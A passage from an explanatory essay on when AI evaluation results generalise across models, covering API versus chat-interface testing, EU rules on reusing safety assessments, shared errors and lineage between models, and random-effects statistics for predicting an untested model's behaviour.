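| Explaining behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes, as it may also take the training data or code |

Closed models pass on the rows where a single case is enough. If a model invents a ruling, that ruling is still invented after the model is no longer available. All the rows further down require the researcher to say what the model *usually* does, or why, so she has to know what she tested.

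The argument is convincing about what can go wrong, but it gives little indication of how often it does. Michaelov and colleagues write that findings on closed models reliably apply only to the researchers' specific runs. Taken literally, this would make last week's evaluation of a chatbot worthless today, and the 25-day comparison suggests that this is too pessimistic. A finding can still be approximately right after a system changes slightly. But nobody can guarantee this for a particular closed model, and Michaelov and colleagues are asking for that guarantee.

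It is harder to say what readers gain when researchers switch to open-weight models. The personnel manager uses two commercial products. Other researchers can exactly reproduce a careful study of OLMo, but she has never used that model, so she has to judge whether the finding applies to another developer's models. A study of her own chatbot avoids that step but may be out of date. IndicSafe found wide differences between models, so the study of her own chatbot, if recent, is probably the better source for rates. The open-weight study is the better source for an explanation of *why* models invent rulings.

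Michaelov and colleagues partly allow for her case. They accept closed models in research on how AI affects people and society, where the systems people use are the right ones to study. They would also accept evaluating a closed system as a complete commercial product if its maker solved the versioning problem, as long as nobody claimed to know which component was responsible for the results. For all other uses, they want researchers to justify choosing a closed model, and they supply a checklist for doing so.

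### The API and the chat window

Most evaluators test through the API because it is easy to automate, while most people use the chat window. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, checked how far results from one hold for the other. They call each form of access a "modality", which includes everything that comes with it, such as the system prompt, the moderation and the search function. In most writing about AI, the word instead distinguishes text from images or sound.

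The team took 198 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They put each question to ChatGPT's website without logging in, and to OpenAI's API under the name that corresponded to the website's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They ran each question three times in each condition, with web search on and off, for a total of 4,812 answers. They collected the answers within a week to limit drift. In the table, a question counts as inconsistent if the three runs did not all give the same answer.

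| Test | Web search | Correct answers: API | Correct answers: chat | Inconsistent questions: API | Inconsistent questions: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

The differences in accuracy between the API and the chat window are small, at two to four percentage points, and on BBQ they may be chance. On SafetyBench they are statistically significant and change direction: the API does better without search and the chat window does better with it. An evaluator who tested only the API with search off would have overestimated the accuracy of every other condition. (The paper also has a remark that chat answers on SafetyBench without search were roughly half as likely to be correct. This misreads an odds ratio.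 They were correct 85.9% of the time, against 88.5%.)

Because a model can give different answers to the same question even through the same interface, Encarnación and colleagues also compared pairs of answers. On BBQ without search, two answers to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time when both came from the API, 10.0% when both came from chat, and 13.0% when one came from each. Most of the disagreement would have occurred without a change of interface, and the change added about three percentage points. The pattern was the same in the other conditions.

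The citations differed far more. With search on, the API and the chat window had only about 4% of their cited web pages and 7% of the websites in common. The chat window cited sources more often than the API on BBQ and less often on SafetyBench. This matters more than two points of accuracy to the manager, who wants to know whether the ruling in her letter exists. It also means that a study of citations through the API is weak evidence about citations in the app. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to the interface, because the team compared sources pooled from three runs on each side. It had checked how much answers differed between repeated runs through the same interface, but did not do this for citations.

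Search lowered accuracy on BBQ in every comparison, by up to eight points, but this probably doesn't contradict the idea that an app with web search would invent fewer court rulings. BBQ gives the model a short story and asks, for instance, whether the grandfather or the grandson was uncomfortable using the phone. The answer is either in the story or impossible to determine, so search results can't help and may distract the model. A web search can help establish whether a court ruling exists, so the BBQ result shouldn't be generalized to questions of that kind.

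I would also put little weight on the paper's findings about refusals. The paper argues that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. This is true in principle, but the evidence is six refusals on four questions, all on BBQ without search.

The study covers one company's product during one week, and it looks at logged-out users, whose answers are more likely to match the API's. People who log in may have a memory of earlier chats and personal settings, which take the product further from the bare model. Encarnación and colleagues cite work by Wang, Ho and Koyejo that found differences between API answers and those that logged-in users received, although it used only 13 prompts. Encarnación's team chose the API model that OpenAI lists as the one in ChatGPT but, like any outside team, could not inspect the weights on either side. They therefore face the credit assignment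 problem again, because they cannot separate the effect of the interface from a possible difference in the model.

### When EU rules let one assessment count for another model

Developers, like readers, need to know when findings about one model hold for another. A company that has spent months checking one model for dangerous abilities would like to reuse the result for the next, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out when it may. AI companies can sign the Code to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the few companies with the most advanced models and covers "systemic risks", including help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

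For each such risk, a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It then need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the status covers every risk, the company also need not send the AI Office, the EU's supervisory body, a new report every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it also need not have independent experts evaluate the model if the model is "already proven comparably safe". "Proven" is too strong, because the Code lets the company make this judgment itself, as long as it justifies the judgment to the AI Office.

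*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three sizes of Claude, at the same time. If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it should not have to assess Sonnet from scratch. The inference from Opus to Sonnet is plausible because the models share a developer and much of their training, and the assessment covers the most capable of them. The Code's conditions also allow cases where such an inference is less plausible.

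A reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. A completed assessment is a good basis for an inference, but a release date is a poor one. Although the public has had time to discover what older models do, and the Code excludes a model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, nobody will have such grounds if nobody has looked for a dangerous ability.

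**The company knows the reference model well.** It needs enough insight into the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the Code, a company that built the model itself is presumed to have this insight. That is reasonable for architecture but much less so for behaviour. DPO, a routine stage of training, widened the faithfulness gap in Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, and a developer could know every detail of that stage without knowing it had this effect.

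**The company foresees no materially different way for harm to occur.** This condition catches obvious differences, such as a new model being able to operate a computer when the old one could not. It supports the inference from the old model to the new one only to the extent that the company can anticipate how the new model might cause harm.

**The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks.** The Code allows for a negligible margin of error and for minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk. How well this condition works depends on the risk. A model that scores no higher than its predecessor on tests of pathogen knowledge and experiment planning is unlikely to help someone build a weapon more than its predecessor would, assuming the tests brought out everything it can do. The risks of manipulation and loss of control depend more on what a model tends to do, and less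 capable models are not always safer. In IndicSafe, the two small, old models gave unsafe answers most often.

Two versions of a model can also get the same score while answering many questions differently. If each answers 85 of 100 questions correctly but they fail on entirely different ones, 30 answers have changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) therefore consider comparing individual answers as well as overall ability profiles. The Code requires only a comparison of scores.

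**The company knows of no difference that could materially increase the risk.** This is the weakest condition, because a company that looks less closely will know of fewer differences. The Code tries to compensate by requiring a wider safety margin where information is lacking. But even a diligent company would struggle to predict a model's behaviour from a description of the changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of further training can alter a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will exist soon.

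Together, the conditions make a reasonable case for applying findings about risks that depend mainly on ability from a thoroughly tested model to a weaker relative with the same safeguards. They make a much weaker case for applying findings about risks that depend on behaviour to a new version that scores the same but was trained differently.

The Code is stricter than most research papers about what counts as a model. When it compares models, "model" means a single version, so a company cannot transfer one version's status to everything it sells under the same name. If the company materially changes a model through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer, and this undermines the case for the model's safety, it has to update its report. For a deliberate change, it must do so before release. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether companies do this. *Silent Updates*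 (2026) points out that the model in the compliance documents may not be the one that users are getting.

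## How alike different models are

Anyone who applies a finding about one model to another assumes that the two are alike. When people say that language models are alike, they may mean any of four things:

- The models' scores rise and fall together. A model that beats another at coding usually beats it at science too.
- They fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer.
- They write similar text, even when many different answers would be acceptable.
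- They share dispositions, such as how readily they refuse a request or flatter the user.

Models can be alike in one of these senses but not the others. The personnel manager's two systems might score the same but miss different questions. Or they might word a letter almost identically, though only one tends to add an invented ruling.

### One scale for many tests

Claims about which model is ahead often rest on a single number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. To calculate it, Epoch AI has to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, does this by "stitching" benchmarks together into one scale.

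A simplified example shows how this can work. Models A and B take an easy test and score 50% and 73%. Models B and C take a hard test and score 27% and 50%. Suppose that each model has a capability c, that each test has a difficulty d, and that the expected score depends only on the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))

A model then scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above and 27% when it is one unit below. If we set the difficulty of the easy test at 0, A has a capability of 0 and B has 1. B scored 27% on the hard test, so that test must have a difficulty of 2, and C must have a capability of 2. C is therefore two units ahead of A, although they have no test in common, and we can predict a score of about 88% for C on the easy test. No set of numbers fits every score in real data, so a computer looks for the set that fits best.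 In Epoch's results, estimated capability rises in a straight line over the years, although the method uses no dates.

All this assumes that one number is nearly enough to describe a model's performance, and statistical analyses suggest that it often is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden dimensions behind many correlated scores, to the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single dimension accounted for 75% of the variation. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the largest component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and no other component stood out from what random data would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts earlier analyses that found two or three dimensions, but one of those analyses covered only 29 models.

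The percentages depend on which models are in the sample. If it mixes small old models with the latest large ones, general ability will explain most of the differences, just as age explains most of the differences in reading scores among children from six to sixteen. Two leading systems differ much less in general ability, so someone choosing between them may care mainly about their other differences. The percentages also depend on the tests. The study of 156 models attributes its single factor partly to a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

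Some abilities may be less closely linked than the overall figures suggest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations among all six of its main benchmarks, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was only 0.04. Since some of its correlations are based on as few as five models, this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated.

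*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent what AI can do, notes that a single index reduces a model's strengths and weaknesses to one number. Epoch warns that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". Epoch's index also supports only relative comparisons. In the example above, we could add 10 to every capability and every difficulty without changing any predicted score, so the manager can't tell from "two units ahead" how many rulings either model will invent. The choice of index can matter too, since one of the audit's results held on Epoch's index and Arena's ratings but not on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

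### Failing on the same questions

Two models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on most of them for that reason alone. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. The one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

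When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on Helm. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would have agreed 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, and a third of the time on Helm, where every question has three. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than this, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

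Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to this agreement when the other features stay the same. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

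On Hugging Face, a common origin was a stronger predictor of shared errors than accuracy was. On Helm, accuracy was a much stronger predictor than a shared company, so the regression predicts more shared errors for two accurate models from different companies than for two average models from the same company. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, the more accurate models also had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared company was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

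Accurate models may share more errors partly because the questions they still get wrong are mainly hard, misleading or faulty. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as having made the same mistake.

A few pairs of models gave suspiciously similar answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions. On those roughly 3,000 questions, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, differing on only about four. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. There may be an undisclosed link, or the leaderboard's records may contain a mistake.

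*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that the company mattered little, this time among models that judge other models' answers. On a benchmark called RewardBench, the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. A user who has one leading model check another may therefore gain less than they would expect from using two companies' models. The average correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges made more errors.

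Models also share errors on questions that are not multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, which can be too high or too low by any amount. Two models' average errors on the same item correlated at 0.83, or at about 0.65 when a few extreme items were given less weight. Faults in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of items with suspect-looking answers changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others.

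*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The real difference is probably smaller, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which produces some correlation however different the forecasters are. The human figures also come from earlier research, not from people who answered the same 568 questions.

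### Attractive wrong answers

Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but in most tests they aren't. Suppose 80% of people who get a question wrong choose the same option because it states a popular misconception, and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options. Two strangers who both got the question wrong would then give the same answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60% on Helm. The 60% figure alone is therefore not evidence that models are more alike than strangers taking the same test.

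The same applies to a finding closer to the manager's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes many of these shared errors to attractive wrong options.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for such options. They had 38 models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each and compared every answer of one model with every answer of another. Their raw measure, CWA, takes all the comparisons in which at least one answer is wrong and gives the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They then calculate what this share would be if the two models had nothing particular in common:

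expected CWA = pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) × h

κ = (CWA − expected CWA) / (1 − expected CWA)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The last term, h, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the other 36 models. If each model is wrong 30% of the time and h is 0.66, as in the example of the popular misconception, the expected share is about 12%. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 24% of the comparisons, κ is 0.14. A κ of 0 means no more shared errors than expected, and a κ of 1 means that whenever one model is wrong, the other gives the same wrong answer.

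The actual averages were close to that, from about 0.09 to 0.17 depending on the group of model pairs. Models share more wrong answers than attractive wrong options alone would produce, but the excess is much smaller than the raw agreement.

The correction may remove too much or too little. If nearly all models have learned the same misconception from the same web pages, the other 36 models have it too, and the formula treats it as a property of the question. So κ shows whether two models are more alike than models in general, which helps someone looking for hidden relationships. The manager should look at the uncorrected figure, because if both her systems accept the same invented ruling, the reason doesn't matter to her. The correction may remove too little because the formula uses each model's overall error rate, although some questions are hard for every model. Models fail together on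 hard questions more often than those rates predict, which can push κ above zero even for unrelated models.

Models can also give the same wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the content of the questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a tendency to choose certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters and not the content, and most of it came from a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Two models that default to "A" on questions they can't answer will make many of the same mistakes, but only on tests with lettered options.

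### Similar text

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers compare the texts themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models. It compared the answers using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers so that a computer can calculate how close two texts are in meaning. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often wrote similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters.

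*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study did not measure how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be. People asked for a metaphor about time may also write mostly about rivers. This is a fair criticism of the claim that models are *unusually* alike. It has less force against the general idea, because Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett that did include people. That work found that models' answers on creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's were.

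Texts with similar meanings, such as two chatbots' comparisons of time to a river, can still differ enough in style to be easily told apart. A classifier by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), identified which model had written a text 97% of the time, even after paraphrasing. It relied mainly on characteristic phrases and formatting.

Models may be becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released since 2023 and concludes that they are becoming less creative in open-ended tasks. The analysis is preliminary, and it measured how similar the answers were, which is not quite the same as creativity, since several models could all give the same creative answer.

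Tieman and Markou measured both text similarity and shared errors in the same 38 models. Each model answered the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times, and the researchers compared these texts with the models' wrong answers on the ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning did not help predict shared errors. The average κ was 0.141 for the pairs of models whose texts were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

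A measure based on file compression did better. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space together than separately. If C is the size after compression and xy is text x followed by text y, the distance is:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two texts that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 600 together have a distance of (600 − 400) / 500 = 0.4. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou then scrambled the order of the bytes in each text to estimate how much of the distance comes from character frequencies alone, and removed that part. On this corrected measure, κ averaged 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant.

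The link is modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and meaning, though it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. It also depends on the correction, since the uncorrected distance gave a slightly positive correlation. The study better supports its negative finding, that we can't infer that two models will make the same mistakes because their answers sound similar.

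### Individual judgement

In IndicSafe, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than twice as often as Llama 4. Such rates do not show whether one model is stricter about everything or the two object to different things. Kriegmair and Wulff distinguished between these possibilities, but for a much simpler behaviour than refusing or flattering. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or masculine a word is. The models gave each rating five times, producing 74.9 million ratings in total.

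They split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + word × model + noise

If the average rating on the scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine) is 4.0 and the models together rate "bridge" 4.5, the extra 0.5 is the *shared consensus* about the word. If one model rates all words 0.2 higher than the others do, that 0.2 is its *general bias*, and we would expect it to rate "bridge" 4.7. If its ratings of the word average 5.5 instead, the extra 0.8 is the *word-by-model interaction*, which is specific to this model and this word. If it rates the word 6 on one occasion, the remaining 0.5 is *noise*.

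On average over the 14 scales, shared consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the word-by-model interaction for 16.9%. General bias and noise together made up the other 51%. These shares depend partly on the settings, because making the sampling less random would reduce the noise and enlarge the other shares. But the method did not create the interaction, since the same analysis found less than 0.033% when Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without any interaction.

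A model's deviations on 13 scales also predicted its deviations on the remaining scale better than other models' deviations did, explaining 1.7 to 3.4 times as much. Kriegmair and Wulff call this pattern "machine individuality".

The amount of individuality depends on the subject. The interaction accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in ratings of how positive or negative a word is, but 34.0% in ratings of its association with men or women. A finding about which words one model considers pleasant should carry over to other models much better than a finding about which words it considers masculine. General bias was unusually large in ratings of morality, so models differed a good deal in how strongly they connected words with morality overall.

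Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict what models do in actual use, and rating single words is very different from deciding whether to help with a request. But their method would work for any behaviour that researchers can test on several models with the same prompts. For example, it could show whether two models with the same refusal rate refuse the same requests.

### Shared data, teachers and weights

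Different models can resemble each other because their developers train them on large, overlapping collections of web pages, which contain the same facts and misconceptions. Training a model on another model's output, which is called distillation, may also pass on that model's habits and errors. A developer can also start from an existing model's weights and train it further, so the new model starts out identical to the old one.

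Companies often don't disclose which of these apply. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) try to infer this from models' output with a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in them. Yax and colleagues treat the opening of a text as the gene and the model's continuation as the allele. They cut off passages of mathematics and computer code after 20 to 100 characters and had the models continue them. Using 128 openings and 32 attempts at each gave a good balance between precision and the cost of running the models. Models divide words into tokens differently, so where necessary they compared only the first four characters of each continuation.

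From the frequencies they calculated a similarity S and a distance D:

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

D = −log S

P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's attempts in which opening g led to continuation a, and the sums run over all openings and continuations. Suppose there is only one opening, "I am writing to". One model continues with "apply" half the time and "complain" half the time, while the other continues with "apply" half the time and "request" half the time. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the bottom is 0.5, so S is 0.5 and the distance D is about 0.69. Two models with identical frequencies have an S of 1 and a D of 0.

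A standard algorithm then turns the distances into a family tree. For five descendants of the model Mistral 7B whose history was public, the tree had the right shape. Applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, the method mostly grouped them by their known families. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although they come from different developers. Each was trained on a version of the same web collection, Common Crawl. Neighbouring models in the tree may therefore have a common ancestor or may only have been trained on similar data. The method is less reliable for chat products because they add hidden text to the prompt, so the models no longer continue the same opening.

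Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict the benchmark scores of model families that they had left out of the calculation, and the predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average. Models that wrote similar continuations therefore tended to have similar scores, although Tieman and Markou found that similarity in meaning was not associated with similar errors.

Researchers need access to two models' weights to show that the models have weights in common. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the arbitrary order of the many small units in a layer, such as its attention heads. If two models started from separate random weights, the unit in the second model that most resembles unit 1 of the first could be anywhere in the layer. If units in the same positions match throughout the layer, coincidence is a very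 unlikely explanation. The test matches up the units and calculates how probable such an orderly result would be if the models had started separately.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, and it identified all 69 related pairs. It detected the relation even for Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Shuffling a model's units to hide its origin could defeat the test, so the researchers developed a second one that still works after shuffling and can compare models with different architectures. They used it to trace which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

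In these tests, two models with separate random starts count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's output. A result of "independent" is therefore no reason to expect the models to make different mistakes.

### A resemblance that lineage did not explain

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines how 14 small models from six families represent true and false statements. It compares each model's internal activity for pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or citizenship, it identifies the main direction in which the activity for true sentences differs from that for false ones. Within a model, some of these directions point almost the same way and others do not, and this pattern can be compared across models.

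The arrangements were similar in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement error. They were absent where the text enters the model and appeared only in later layers, so they did not simply reflect the wording of the sentences.

The results did not support Vicidomini's suspicion that distillation was the reason. Two models trained from scratch without a teacher fitted the common arrangement better than both families of distilled models, which had learned from larger teachers. Belonging to the same family still made a small difference, with an average of 0.86 within families and 0.79 across them.

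One independent researcher ran this study, on models with no more than about 3 billion parameters, and two models without a teacher are weak evidence for ruling out distillation in general. But the small family effect fits the studies of errors, where a shared company added two percentage points on Helm and a shared family made no measurable difference to numerical estimates. A plausible explanation is that the models learned about the same world from similar text. A finding that depends on this shared knowledge could carry over between models with no common ancestor.

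Close relatives, for their part, can behave quite differently, as Tulu-3 70B did before and after its DPO stage.

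## Treating the tested models as a sample

Generative AI models have enough in common that testing some of them provides evidence about others, but they differ too much for one model to represent them all. How much can be learned from a study about untested models therefore depends on how many models it covered and how much those models differed.

Suppose a research group extends the April study to ten chatbots. It asks each one the same employment-law questions, first without web search and then with it, and measures how much search lowers the share of answers that cite an invented ruling. The average reduction is 8 percentage points, but some chatbots improve much more than others, and one or two may get worse. The ten chatbots don't include the personnel manager's drafting system.

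### These ten models, or models like these

The group can analyse its results in two ways. A *fixed-effects* analysis treats the ten chatbots as the whole subject. It estimates an effect for each of them and supports no claim about any other. A *random-effects* analysis treats them as a sample from a larger population of models, and estimates the average effect in that population and how widely the effects vary:

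θⱼ = μ + uⱼ, where uⱼ has a mean of 0 and a variance of τ²

Here θⱼ is the true effect in model j, μ is the population average and uⱼ is the model's deviation from μ. If μ is 8 points and search lowers inventions by 14 points in one chatbot, its deviation is 6 points. The variance of these deviations, τ², is the *between-model variance*. Asking each chatbot more questions improves the estimate of its θⱼ, but estimating μ and τ much better requires testing more chatbots.

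*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) builds this idea into software for the UK AI Security Institute. It also improves the estimates for individual models through *partial pooling*, which moves each result towards the average, and moves it further when there is less data behind it. In a simple version, if τ is 6, the average effect is 8 and a chatbot's measured effect is 20 with a standard error of 6, the best estimate for that chatbot is 14, halfway between 8 and 20. With a standard error of 3, it is 17.6.

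The software needs a starting assumption about how much models differ. When Luettgau and colleagues compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they assume that the standard deviation between models is very likely below 0.2 on a log-odds scale, or about five percentage points for scores near 50%. Two models provide too little data to correct this assumption if it is wrong. The assumption matters little for comparing the two, but it would make a prediction about a third model far too confident, given that rates of unsafe answers in IndicSafe ran from 1% to 50%.

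Researchers also use random effects for reasons other than generalising to other models. *DEPART* (2026) analyses seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages. Estimating every combination of model and language separately would take hundreds of terms, many based on little data, and random effects keep those estimates stable. A study's use of random effects is therefore not evidence that its findings apply to models in general.

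It also matters which differences between models the analysis allows for. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main analyses with its six models treated "as a sample from a broader population of architectures". In one of them, a change in how the models remembered the conversation altered the odds of one kind of error by a factor of about six, and differences between models accounted for 36% of the variance. But the analysis only let the models differ in how often they made the error. It assumed that the change in memory had the same effect in all of them, so the narrow margin of error around that effect doesn't account for the possibility that the effect differs in a seventh model. *DEPART* avoids this assumption for one of its predictors, the number of tokens a model needs per word, by estimating a separate effect for each model. The web-search study would have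 to do the same for search, because the manager wants to know the effect of search.

### The average model and the next model

Suppose the ten effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, and ignore for now the error in measuring each one. The group can then calculate two 95% intervals:

average effect: 8 ± 2.26 × 6 / √10, or 3.7 to 12.3

effect in one new model: 8 ± 2.26 × 6 × √(1 + 1/10), or −6.2 to 22.2

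The multiplier 2.26 comes from the t distribution and accounts for having only ten models. Most papers report the first interval, which supports the claim that search reduces invented rulings in the average chatbot. The manager needs the second, the *prediction interval*, which is the range in which we expect the result for one more, untested model to fall. In her system, search could do anything from preventing 22 invented rulings per 100 answers to adding six. If the true average is 8, the true standard deviation is 6 and the effects follow a bell curve, search increases invented rulings in about one model in eleven.

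The two intervals respond very differently to a larger sample. The table assumes the same average and standard deviation throughout.

| Models tested | Interval for the average effect | Prediction interval for one new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6.9 to 22.9 | −21.8 to 37.8 |
| 6 | 1.7 to 14.3 | −8.7 to 24.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 to 12.3 | −6.2 to 22.2 |
| 30 | 5.8 to 10.2 | −4.5 to 20.5 |
| 100 | 6.8 to 9.2 | −4.0 to 20.0 |

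With 100 models, the group would know the average to within about a point but still could not tell the manager whether search helps in her system. Most of the uncertainty about the next model comes from real differences between models, which a larger sample does not reduce.

However, some of the measured spread is error from asking each chatbot a limited number of questions. If each chatbot's effect has a standard error of 3 points for this reason, the true standard deviation between models is closer to √(6² − 3²), or 5.2 points. A study with few questions per model will make models look more different than they are unless the analysis corrects for this error.

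The standard deviation is itself uncertain, especially in small samples. If ten models show a standard deviation of 6, the true value could plausibly lie between 4 and 11. If three models show the same standard deviation, it could lie between 3 and 38. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) acknowledges this problem. It attributes 1.6% of the variance in sentiment scores to the provider, based on 12,933 answers about 20 brands, in eight languages and from three providers. With only three providers, that figure is a poor guide to how much a fourth would differ.

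Żatuchin also found that one unusual member of a sample can account for most of the apparent spread. Language explained 26.5% of the variance with all eight languages in the data, but only 5.1% without English. Leaving out any other language hardly changed the figure. A single unusual chatbot could inflate an estimate of τ in the same way, so the calculation is worth repeating with each model left out in turn.

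### When none of the tested models does it

Now suppose that none of the ten chatbots ever reveals a user's personal details to another user. If a share p of all models does this, the chance that ten randomly chosen models all turn out to be free of it is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level, we set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

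For n = 10, p is 26%, so ten clean results are compatible with a population in which a quarter of models have the fault. It would take 59 clean models to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

The same formula applies to exceptions. Zahraei and colleagues found a faithfulness gap in all 22 model versions they tested. Even if those versions had been independent, up to 13% of models could have lacked the gap. But 13 of the 22 versions belonged to two series. If each of those series counts as a single model, 11 models remain and the limit rises to 24%.

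All this assumes that the researchers would have noticed the behaviour in any model that has it. A chatbot that leaks nothing in 200 test conversations could still leak in up to 1.5% of all conversations.

### Relatives count for less

Few samples consist of unrelated models. Suppose that the group tests twelve chatbots from four families, with three in each. How much the relatives resemble each other can be expressed as a within-family correlation ρ, which is the share of the between-model variance that lies between families. If ρ is 0, belonging to the same family makes no difference, and if it is 1, all members of a family show the same effect. With n models in families of m, the *effective number of models* is:

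n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, the effective sample size is 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 5.5, so the twelve chatbots give about as precise an estimate of the average as five or six unrelated ones would. With a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the average is 2.6 points. Ignoring families would give 1.7.

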